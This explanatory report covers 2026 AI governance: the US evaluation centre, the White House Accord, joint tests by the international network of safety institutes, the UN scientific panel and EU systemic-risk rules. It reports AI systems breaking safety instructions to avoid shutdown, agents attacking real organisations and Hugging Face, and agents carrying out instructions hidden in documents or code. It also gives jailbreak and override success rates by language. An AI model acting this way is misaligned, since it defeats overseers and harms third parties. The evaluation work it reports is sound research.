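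But the government published neither the results nor the standard the models had to meet, so outsiders cannot tell whether a worse result would have kept GPT-5.6 off the market or whether officials had already decided to allow its release. Transformer judged that the centre was only "peripherally involved" in both cases. It also noted that the companies' reports on these models credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with none. The centre may have found some that nobody disclosed.

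### The White House Accord

By September, public alarm about AI agents escaping their developers' control had put more pressure on Trump to respond. On 29 September, he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company agreed to monitor, during training and use, what their frontier models can do and how well the models follow human intentions. Under the accord, safeguards should cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unauthorised access to computer systems.

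The accord also asks each company to keep an internal monitoring team, commission outside assessments and set up an independent board committee. The committee receives the audit reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would face embarrassment but no penalty.

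Board committees could help, because directors who have received a written warning cannot easily claim ignorance later. The outside assessments are weaker than they sound, because a company chooses and pays its assessor and can limit what the assessor sees.

Published accounts of the accord mention no role for the centre, and by November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked the Associated Press what government testing was for if companies set up their own evaluations and hired outsiders to check them. One answer is that the centre can do two things a private auditor often cannot: test a model against classified information, and use the same methods to compare companies. The accord would be stronger if it required companies to accept such tests.

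### Closer to the White House

In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and gave it 120 days to recommend how the government should respond to advanced AI. Its subjects include cybersecurity, biosecurity and how companies report breaches. The administration also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run the centre, CNA reported.

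An official defended the move, saying it would fix poor coordination with the Commerce Department. It might also bring the centre more money and attention, and the centre seems to need both, judging by the June episodes. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could alter or suppress inconvenient findings. Publishing the findings would be the best protection against that, because outsiders could compare them with the decisions, but the centre has largely stopped publishing.

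Congress has considered giving the centre a firmer legal basis. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June 2026, would write the centre's duties into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of whether it should leave NIST. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and have the centre license private auditors. Frontier developers would have to hire an auditor, but would not have to follow its recommendations. Neither bill had become law when Transformer described them in July. Both would make the centre harder for a president to abolish, but by Transformer's account neither would let it stop a release. Senator Bernie Sanders has since backed a much stricter bill, which would ban the development of AI that surpasses people at every mental task, with penalties like those for illegally developing nuclear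 weapons, according to Tom's Hardware.

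## The international network of AI safety institutes

The British institute and the American centre belong to a network of ten government bodies. The network launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members test models together and try to agree on how to test them well, but they do not rule on whether any particular model is safe.

### What the members agreed

Ten countries and the European Union signed the agreement behind the network in Seoul in May 2024. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they said they wanted their technical methods to be compatible. They also listed possible steps, such as building tests together, sharing information about models and their risks, and monitoring safety incidents. They intended to use assessments like the International Report to guide and align their policies.

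The network's founding members differed slightly from the group that signed in Seoul. Germany and Italy had signed but did not join as individual countries, although the European Commission joined. Kenya joined without having signed.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes promised less in its mission statement than the governments had suggested in Seoul. The statement omitted incident monitoring and qualified each of its four priorities with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". Members planned to share the results of their own tests with the same qualification, so a member that found a serious flaw in a model could withhold the finding without breaking its commitment.

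### Ten unequal members

Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore had set up institutes by mid-2024, according to the Atlantic Council, and the EU had a safety unit in its AI Office. The AI Office has an unusual legal role among the members because it also applies the AI Act, while the others mostly test, advise or write guidance. The British institute's budget is several times the American centre's.

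*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) and *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) report on the network's joint tests and give some idea of what each member can contribute.

| Member | Examples of its part in the joint tests |
|---|---|
| Singapore | Ran most of the second test and led half of the third |
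| UK | Helped run the first test and led the cyber half of the third |
| US | Helped run the first test; not among the participants in the other two |
| European Commission | Ran cyber tests |
| Australia | Ran its own tests in Mandarin, as well as cyber tests |
| Japan | Translated test questions and ran its own tests in Japanese |
| Canada | Checked answers in Cantonese and Telugu |
| France | Tried out different instructions for an automated grader |
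| Kenya | Checked answers in Kiswahili and wrote ten tasks about fraud |
| South Korea | Studied the effects of model size and settings |

China and India have comparable bodies but are not members, partly because neither body existed when the network began. India announced its AI Safety Institute in January 2025, and the China AI Safety and Development Association appeared the following month. But the network still had the same ten members in July 2026, and its mission statement contains no procedure for admitting others.

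Politics probably explains more in China's case. The Seoul signatories built on the testing plan from Bletchley Park, which had not included China either. The American centre takes part in the network partly to "counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). It is therefore unlikely to welcome a Chinese institute. With China absent, Australia checked the network's answers in Mandarin. India's absence is harder to explain, since the members arranged to meet at its summit in February 2026. India may not have asked to join.

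### Three joint tests

| | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | November 2024 | First results February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Participants | US, UK and Singapore | All members except the US | All members except the US |
| Main models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed models for fraud and leaks, two for cyber |
| Languages | 14, in one part | 10 | 9, for fraud and leaks |
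| Tasks | Mathematics, reading and general knowledge | Harmful requests and attempts to get round safeguards | Fraud, leaks of private information, and hacking challenges |

The members were mainly testing their own methods. If two institutes get different scores for the same model, a government cannot tell whether a difference between two models is real.

### The same model, different scores

In the first test, three institutes gave Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K. All three showed it eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same examples. Yet Singapore's first score was 89.9% and the American score was 96.4%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

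The gap of 6.5 percentage points between Singapore's score and the American one is too large to be due to chance. For a success rate *p* on *n* questions, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is √(p(1 − p)/n). The standard GSM8K test has 1,319 questions. If both institutes used all of them, the standard error is 0.83 percentage points for Singapore's score and 0.51 for the American one. If the two runs were also independent, the standard error of the gap is √(0.83² + 0.51²), or about 1 point.

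The teams compared their code, read through the model's answers and found two causes. Their programs picked out the final answer from the model's reasoning in different ways and set different limits on how much the model could write. A program can mark a correct answer wrong because it is in an unexpected format, and a model that runs out of space may never reach its answer. After the teams fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, which is about 83 more correct answers from the same model.

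Britain's score of 94.8% was still 1.6 points below the American score, a gap of about two standard errors. The gap may be due to Britain's different worked examples or to chance.

The institutes deliberately created a larger gap in SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions the text does not answer. They scored it with F1, which combines precision and recall: *F*₁ = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Precision (*P*) falls when an answer includes wrong material, and recall (*R*) falls when it leaves out correct material.

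| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | None | Yes | Detailed and adjusted for this test | 82.7 |

The American team spent longer drawing out the model's best performance, while the British score is closer to what a casual user might get. None of these scores is a mistake, but the Americans changed both the reasoning and the instructions, so the results do not show how much each change helped. The 9.4-point gap is also larger than the six-point gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on science questions in the American centre's 2026 study. A table comparing models could therefore be misleading if its figures came from institutes with different testing methods.

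The American team also tested the model's general knowledge in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the test's worked examples were all in English, which may explain some of the gap.

### What translation changes

The second test examined languages more carefully. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), which presented the first results in Paris. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and ways to bypass safeguards.

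Vij and colleagues found that safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. On average, people judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The gap between languages was much larger for some kinds of attack. In Japan's own runs, attempts to override a model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. On privacy, though, both models did worse in English than in several other languages.

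Some of these differences came from the translations, because a literal translation can turn a harmful request into a harmless one. One English prompt asked for help to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word meaning "copy", which is much more innocent. Another prompt asked for copyrighted poetry, but T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was already out of copyright in Canada, whose team was checking the Cantonese answers. Most of the mismatches between English and other languages, though, came from differences in what the models wrote rather than from how people marked it.

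### When a model marks the answers

People cannot read every answer in a large test, so institutes often use another model as a grader. In one French example, a model had instructions to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It replied that it could not reveal the password, but that it was not "Delta012". The grader rated the secret as safe, even though the reply contained the password.

The Japanese results show why a low rate of disagreement between graders and people can be falsely reassuring. The table gives the results for 400 answers from each model.

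| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers people found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Unacceptable answers the grader caught | 41 | 11 |
| Share of unacceptable answers it missed | 49% | 63% |
| Disagreement with people on acceptability | 10% | 5% |
| Acceptable answers, according to people | 80% | 93% |
| Acceptable answers, according to the grader | 90% | 97% |

The grader's verdicts matched people's more often for Model 2, but only because that model gave fewer bad answers. The grader missed a larger share of those bad answers. It never rejected an answer that people had accepted, so it could be useful for finding some bad answers, but not for certifying that the rest are safe. The people marking the answers could see the grader's verdicts, which may have increased the agreement.

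The third test kept those verdicts off the main marking sheet and used two graders. These graders disagreed with people more often than in the second test, in 15–36% of cases for one grader and 23–41% for the other, depending on the language. The two tests used different models and tasks, so the separate marking is only one possible reason. Agents are also harder to judge. In some tasks, an agent began a harmful job, then stopped to ask a question. People marked this as a failure, but some graders passed it because the agent had not finished.

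### Testing agents

The network published the third test to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). One half of the test covered fraud and leaks of private information. Some tasks were openly malicious, while others were innocent but either had harmful instructions hidden in a file or web page or left out details that a careful agent would ask about.

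The two agents passed an average of 46% and 23% of the tasks. Seah and colleagues counted refusing an innocent task, or being unable to complete it for technical reasons, as a failure, as well as dangerous behavior. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks failed in execution. A minister who wants to know how often the agents behaved dangerously would therefore need separate figures for harmful actions and incompetence.

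The simulated tools also caused problems. For instance, a search tool modelled on the software site GitHub did not accept common GitHub commands, so an agent could fail because it knew the real site. Each model had only 156 tasks per language, so a difference of two percentage points was about three tasks.

For the cyber half, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on 40 professional-level hacking challenges from a set called Cybench and 79 challenges from another called Intercode. They changed one setting at a time. The US did not take part, but its centre had built the version of Cybench they used. The choice of challenges affected the results most. Changing the instructions or removing one tool made no significant difference, though one model did worse when its output was more random.

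Small differences had large effects in the first test. But the problems that had lowered Singapore's mathematics score were much less likely to occur in this one, because a program can easily check the answer to a hacking challenge and the models already had a lot of room to write.

The result on token limits is already out of date. Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens barely helped, and Seah and colleagues found that the benefit had faded before 1 million. Less than a year later, Mythos Preview kept improving up to 100 million tokens in the UK institute's tests, so tests with a limit that was generous in 2025 may underestimate what a newer model can do.

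### A new name without "safety"

In December 2025, the network's members met in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, said the name reflected the network's changing priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain also became the network's coordinator, which lets it help shape the shared work, but the announcement gave it no authority over the other members.

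MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) drew attention to the word dropped from the network's name. There is a good case that the new name is more accurate, because the joint tests had always been about methods, and the second and third did not identify which model had produced which result. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* took a similar view, describing the change as a longer-term emphasis on rigorous, comparable evaluation.

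The timing also suggests a political reason. Britain and the US had both removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes earlier that year. The American centre had missed two joint tests in a row, but it hosted the meeting in San Diego. Two months later, NIST said the centre would use the network to advocate for American interests. Other members may have accepted a more neutral name to keep the US involved, though this is a guess.

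Both explanations could be true, and the change went beyond the name. In 2024, the founders wrote about understanding the risks of advanced AI and minimising harm. The British announcement of the new name mentioned trust and adoption, but not risk or harm.

### What counts as good practice

In February 2026, the network published eight points of agreement. Its members agreed that evaluators should first decide what they want to find out, explain their methods so that others can repeat the work, and check the results for errors. Evaluators should also give a measure of uncertainty, test in different languages and cultures, and write conclusions that policymakers can understand. The joint tests had shown how much can go wrong when evaluators neglect these basic rules of science.

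UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists several questions that members had not settled. One was whether an evaluation should start from a "risk model", an account of how the ability it measures could lead to real-world harm. Members had a reasonable argument against always requiring one, since some tests only compare general performance. They could therefore agree on how to measure an ability without agreeing that every measurement needs a link to harm. The other questions were what to test first when money is short, how much to publish, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole system rather than just the model inside it.

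Members met again in Seoul in July 2026, at the time of another research conference, and completed their first best-practice guide. The guide covers tests that a program or another model marks automatically. The Australian edition, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), describes its intended readers as outside evaluators who assess models for governments and businesses.

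Much of the advice addresses problems that arose in the joint tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to use the same marking rules for every model, check automated graders against a sample of human judgements, and keep full records of each run. It also tells them to record which company hosted the model, because a model's abilities can vary with how the host runs it.

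The guide recommends that evaluators who adjust instructions to get the best from a model try out their changes on one set of questions and report the score on another, which they have not looked at. Otherwise they may end up with instructions that suit those particular questions and overstate what the model can do. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and saving 20–30% for the final score. That would leave only 8 to 12 of Cybench's 40 challenges for the final score, so each one would change it by at least 8 percentage points. Evaluators with small tests would need more questions.

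The guide leaves out several subjects that matter most to governments. It does not cover how to interpret results, although the founders named shared interpretation as a priority in 2024. It also excludes tests of safeguards, of how models tend to behave, and of how much they help people carry out a task. It does not cover agents either, though some of its advice applies to them.

The gap on agents soon mattered. The guide advises turning off internet access unless a test needs it, mainly so that models cannot look up the answers. The day after Australia published its edition on 24 July, agents in the UK institute's cyber tests began using their internet access against real people and organisations. Members had already chosen agents as a focus for their next guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

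Some members have published their own answers to the February questions. The Canadian institute favours openness about methods but would withhold dangerous details, such as questions about biological weapons. France's institute recommends first asking which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then starting with quick tests. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* argues that tests should reflect how people will use a particular system. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), lists another contribution from the EU AI Office's safety unit. These papers represent their authors' views, so they are weaker evidence of international agreement than the joint guide.

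### From shared methods to policy

The network is most likely to influence policy through standards. Its guide builds on a NIST draft, and the Seoul signatories said they wanted to promote international standards. A method that ten governments accept could later appear in a contract, a national standard or a regulator's instructions. Britain is well placed to help because it coordinates the network and has promised draft standards for the G20.

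The EU offers a more direct route. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for evaluations with valid and reproducible results, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes in the guide. Officials still have to decide what such an evaluation looks like, and the AI Office could draw on the network's methods. Any legal force would come from the EU's rules and would not extend to the network's other members.

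The network's founding statement contains no procedure for issuing a joint verdict on a model, which makes cooperation easier. The US has stayed in the network despite refusing to back the 2026 International Report, perhaps because agreeing on how to run a test commits it to much less than agreeing on what the results mean.

But if a model alarmed one member, the others would have no duty to test it or to act. They might also be unable to test it, because membership does not give them access to companies' models. Before releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reportedly withheld it from safety agencies outside the United States, so nine of the network's ten members could not test it then, even though they could agree on how to test such a model.

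## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

The network's members can compare testing methods because each has staff who know how to test a model, but most countries have no such staff. The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a finding by the UN's trade and development body that 118 countries, mainly poorer ones, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. The panel is supposed to give all 193 UN members the same account of the evidence, whether or not they can examine a model themselves.

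### From a recommendation to a resolution

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up a High-Level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. In September 2024, the body recommended an independent scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. Member states accepted both ideas that month in the Global Digital Compact, as Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) recounts. They settled the details almost a year later in resolution 79/325.

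Under the resolution, the panel reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It has no mandate to test models or demand data from companies. Its members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, who can answer questions from the General Assembly up to twice a year.

The UN General Assembly asked for a balance of regions and of men and women among the 40 members. No more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Candidates have to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and keep those disclosures up to date once appointed. The resolution doesn't specify which interests would disqualify someone or give the public access to the disclosures. It does require donors' contributions to be public.

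The ban on military subjects is awkward in practice. The panel interprets it as covering the misuse of chemical and biological technologies where it concerns the military. A model that could help a terrorist make a pathogen could also help a state's weapons programme, but the panel is allowed to discuss only the terrorist threat.

### The vote on the members

More than 2,600 people applied, according to the United Nations (2026). Guterres recommended 40 of them, and in February 2026 the General Assembly appointed all 40 for three years. In a recorded vote requested by the United States, 117 member states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not take part.

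Six months after the Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue without a vote, the American delegate called them "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. This is a weak objection to the panel itself, which cannot regulate anything. It makes more sense as a worry about what might follow, since the Dialogue discusses governance and uses the panel's findings.

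Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, saying he had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a state-owned bank. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives no reasons for the votes of Paraguay and Tunisia. Britain's delegate urged the new members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

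The members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. Eight are from Africa. The panel includes computer scientists, doctors, a philosopher and a journalist, Maria Ressa of the Philippines, who co-chairs it with Bengio. As UN "experts on mission", the members promise not to take instructions from any government.

Independence from companies is harder to judge. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, says some members come from the private sector. One of the two Chinese members, Jian Wang, founded Alibaba's cloud computing business. People with such experience know things that academics do not, but some might have a commercial interest in the findings. Readers cannot easily see which ones, because the preliminary report lists members by country rather than employer.

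### A report in a few months

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. In between, it held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. According to the United Nations transcript of the launch, Ressa said the members wrote the text in "about a month and a half". Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, helped pay for the work. The staff who helped with drafting answered to the panel on content, so that UN officials would not control what the panel said.

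This speed was necessary for governments to have the report in Geneva the following week, but the report contains errors that a longer review would probably have caught. In comparing old and new jobs, the summary uses 1945 while the chapter on the economy uses 1940. The panel also describes a "1,000% surge" in security fixes to the Firefox browser, but an increase from 20–30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026 is a rise of between 1,300% and 2,000%. These errors do not undermine the main findings.

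Ressa described the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people from different countries had to agree on it. Contested claims needed the most evidence and negotiation. The need for agreement makes exaggeration less likely, but it may also have removed warnings that only some members thought the evidence supported. The disclaimer says that no member has to endorse every point, but it doesn't identify the points in dispute. Britain's request was a good one because the panel's account of its process gives the number of meetings but doesn't explain how members settled disagreements.

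### What it found on safety

The report covers seven domains:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The panel's central warning is that safeguards are not keeping up with AI's capabilities. It says this is partly because companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly receive the data that developers choose to share. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, for which rigorous independent assessment is standard. Even the British and American testing bodies depend on developers' permission.

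The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. In laboratory experiments, some systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Having a person approve every step, or only the last one, may not improve the outcome. The panel suggests that people focus on decisions that are uncertain, depend heavily on context, involve ethical judgement or cannot yet be checked automatically.

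Attackers can also manipulate agents. By hiding instructions in documents or code, they got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in 84% of attempts in the worst case.

The report stands out most for its coverage of harms that debates about frontier models rarely mention, including harms to speakers of languages with little training data. One such language is Tigrinya, which has 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation to or from these languages can be dangerous. One system turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Models are also more likely to give unsafe answers in these languages, which is consistent with the results of the network's second joint test.

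The panel gives similar attention to child safety. It cites an estimate that 1.2 million children across 11 countries in the global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. It also cites research that found harmful responses in 9% of interactions when people used general-purpose chatbots for mental health. Neither problem requires a frontier model, so a government that tested only the newest systems could miss both.

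### What it could not establish

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists seven areas in which it could not draw confident conclusions. On biological and chemical weapons, it found that AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs, but could not say how large the danger is or what would have to happen for it to lead to a deliberate pandemic. The International Report's position is similar.

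As in the International Report, the evidence on jobs was mixed. Among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment fell by about 15% relative to other workers, while Danish studies found almost no effect. The panel suggested that national institutions may explain the difference. It could not tell whether productivity gains on individual tasks will lead to faster growth for whole economies.

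There is no standard way to measure AI's environmental footprint, and the effects of its global supply chain need more study. No one knows how millions of private conversations with chatbots affect a society over time. The panel also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary codes, but found little evidence about which ones work, and this gap matters most to a government deciding what to do next.

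### Describing without prescribing

Journalists at the launch pressed the co-chairs on why the report made no recommendations. One asked why it did not propose an international body to examine models before release. The question was topical because the American government had lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 the day before. Another journalist pointed out that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, had spent decades describing a problem without solving it.

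Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and make it harder to provide evidence. He argued that questions of fact should stay separate from questions of what people want, because mixing them distorts the facts, and cited the political wrangling over IPCC summaries as an example. The Dialogue would handle policy instead.

The report does not always keep to this rule. The panel goes beyond describing the evidence when it writes that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems. It also calls a UN-based forum "one promising option" for continuous talks between governments, developers and scientists. That may be right, but readers have some reason to be sceptical when a UN panel sees promise in a larger role for the UN. The rule did not apply to Guterres, who told governments "Do not wait" at the launch, according to the United Nations' *Press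 Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

### What governments did in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, co-chaired it. Preparations took six months and drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Attendance figures vary. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 4,200 people and 170 countries.

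The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gave the panel an hour to present its findings straight after the opening ceremony. Governments then discussed safety, human rights, the opportunities AI offers, and the divide between countries that have it and those that do not. According to the IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, Guterres named four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency.

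Governments were there to hold discussions rather than to approve the panel's findings or adopt rules. The resulting text was a summary by the co-chairs, López and Tammsaar, of the discussions and where views seemed to be converging. Recurring themes included closing the AI divide, building skills and infrastructure, protecting children and human rights, and cooperating across borders. Because the co-chairs drafted the summary themselves, it does not commit any government to anything.

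Those themes match parts of the preliminary report, but this is weak evidence that the report influenced anyone. When the Assembly appointed the panel in February, China had already asked it to treat capacity-building as a core issue, and a bloc of developing countries had called for a fair share in shaping AI governance. In Geneva the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026). The report gave these governments evidence for demands they were already making, which is useful to them in negotiations.

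### What is due in New York

The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, is more ambitious. Its co-chairs will hold consultations in which governments try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. Any agreement will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027. These understandings would fall well short of a treaty, but governments would have to negotiate them, unlike the Geneva summary.

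The panel's first comprehensive report is due in time for that meeting. The panel also plans shorter briefs on subjects such as child safety, the environment and whether governance instruments work. The brief on governance instruments could be especially valuable because it would address the gap that most makes the preliminary report hard to act on.

The same review may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. Members' terms run until February 2029, but the Assembly could change or end the panel's mandate before then. The panel will publish its first full report shortly before governments consider its future, which gives members a reason to avoid offending powerful states. They have some protection because they were appointed as individuals and promised to refuse instructions.

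### How it compares with the International Report

| | International Report, 2026 edition | UN panel's preliminary report |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Governments at the Bletchley summit | UN General Assembly |
| Scope | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, except military uses |
| Authors | Just over 30 writers, with more than 100 expert advisers | 40 members from 37 countries |
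| Final say | Bengio | Broad consensus of the members |
| Governments' part | Their nominees comment on drafts | They appoint the members and can question the co-chairs |
| Preparation | About a year, including planning | Just over three months |
| References | 1,451 | 386 |

The International Report is the better source on the most serious risks. It examines biological weapons and loss of control in detail, while the UN panel covers biological weapons in a few sentences. The UN panel gives better coverage of languages, children and the needs of poorer countries, and it considers benefits as well as risks.

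The panel's report was also more up to date when governments received it. The International Report had relied on a seven-month doubling time for the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, while the UN panel gave a range of four to seven months and showed that the pace had increased since late 2024. Despite the panel's speed, its report did not stay current for long. Its evidence of AI systems resisting control came mainly from laboratories, and later that month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

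### Duplication or legitimacy

One argument that the two reports duplicate each other is that they share people. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel. Balaraman Ravindran, the panel's Indian member, also contributed to the first *International AI Safety Report*. The two bodies also work in similar ways. Both review published research, decline to recommend policies and organise their advice around the evidence dilemma.

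The two reports also share evidence. The UN panel's bibliography has two separate entries for the 2026 International Report, and the panel relies on it for the evidence dilemma, the claim that safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, and the difficulty of controlling open models. A minister who finds the same warning in both reports may think two groups reached it independently, when one was partly citing the other. Writing both reports also takes up the time of a small pool of experts, and officials in small countries have to read both.

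The main argument for a universal body is that more governments may trust its findings. The International Report has mostly Western writers and a British secretariat. A government that suspects it of reflecting Western priorities may find it easier to accept findings from a panel with members from Russia, Iran, China and eight African countries. Ressa said that differences between nations had not been the hardest part of the work. Mila reported that the co-chairs call their report a common baseline for governments everywhere, not just for the few countries that develop AI.

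This advantage is limited. The February vote gave the panel's members a mandate but did not commit any state to their conclusions, and only about 61% of UN member states voted in favor. The United States, which had also declined to back the 2026 International Report, voted against. The panel therefore lacks the support of the government with the most influence over frontier developers, despite the UN's universal membership and the two Americans on the panel.

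Bengio's double role makes it easier to divide the work between the two bodies, as he has suggested, but it also means one scientist's judgement influences both accounts of the most disputed risks. He has less power at the UN, where he shares the chair and the resolution gives him no final say over the text. Still, the panel would be a better check on the International Report if people who had worked on neither reviewed its chapters on frontier risks.

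The strongest argument for keeping both is that they overlap much less outside those chapters. The UN panel could openly rely on the International Report for frontier risks and spend most of its effort on subjects the report leaves out, such as child safety and the environment. It would also help if they agreed on a definition of loss of control. Otherwise, a minister who asked Bengio whether the Hugging Face attack counted could get a different answer depending on which body he was speaking for.

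## The EU scientific panel and its legal power to raise an alert

The EU panel's 60 experts have slightly more power than the UN panel, whose findings nobody has to act on. When the experts send the European Commission's AI Office a qualified alert about a model, the office has to decide whether to act. It can demand documents, test the model and eventually fine the developer, but it can also close the alert without acting.

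### What the Act means by systemic risk

The Act's toughest rules for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk". Article 3 defines this as a risk that comes specifically from the high-impact capabilities of such models and can spread widely through the products that companies build on them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because the model reaches so many people or because it could foreseeably harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission summarises this as large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from others with an equivalent impact. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives the Commission's examples, which include biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

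The Act has a separate category of "high-risk" systems, which depends on how people use a system, for instance in credit scoring. A model can pose a systemic risk before anyone knows how people will use it. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares such a model to a powerful jet engine that could go into civilian or military aircraft.

The Act's first test for which models count is the amount of computing used in training. It presumes a model has high-impact capabilities if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The number of operations is commonly estimated as 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of weights in the model and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. Llama 3.1 405B, the Meta model in the network's first joint test, has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which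 gives roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the panel.

### The code that Bengio helped to write

Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The AI Office chose 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, and more than 1,000 companies, researchers and campaign groups could comment on it. Three working groups drafted the chapter on safety and security. Their chairs were Bengio (technical safeguards), Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna (risk assessment) and the former MEP Marietje Schaake (governance).

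Under that chapter, a developer must write down how it will judge risks and what level of risk it will accept. It must always consider four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It then tests the model, normally with help from independent outside evaluators, and sends the AI Office a report before putting the model on the market. If a serious incident occurs, the developer must file a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The deadline is two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure and 15 days for harms such as serious property damage.

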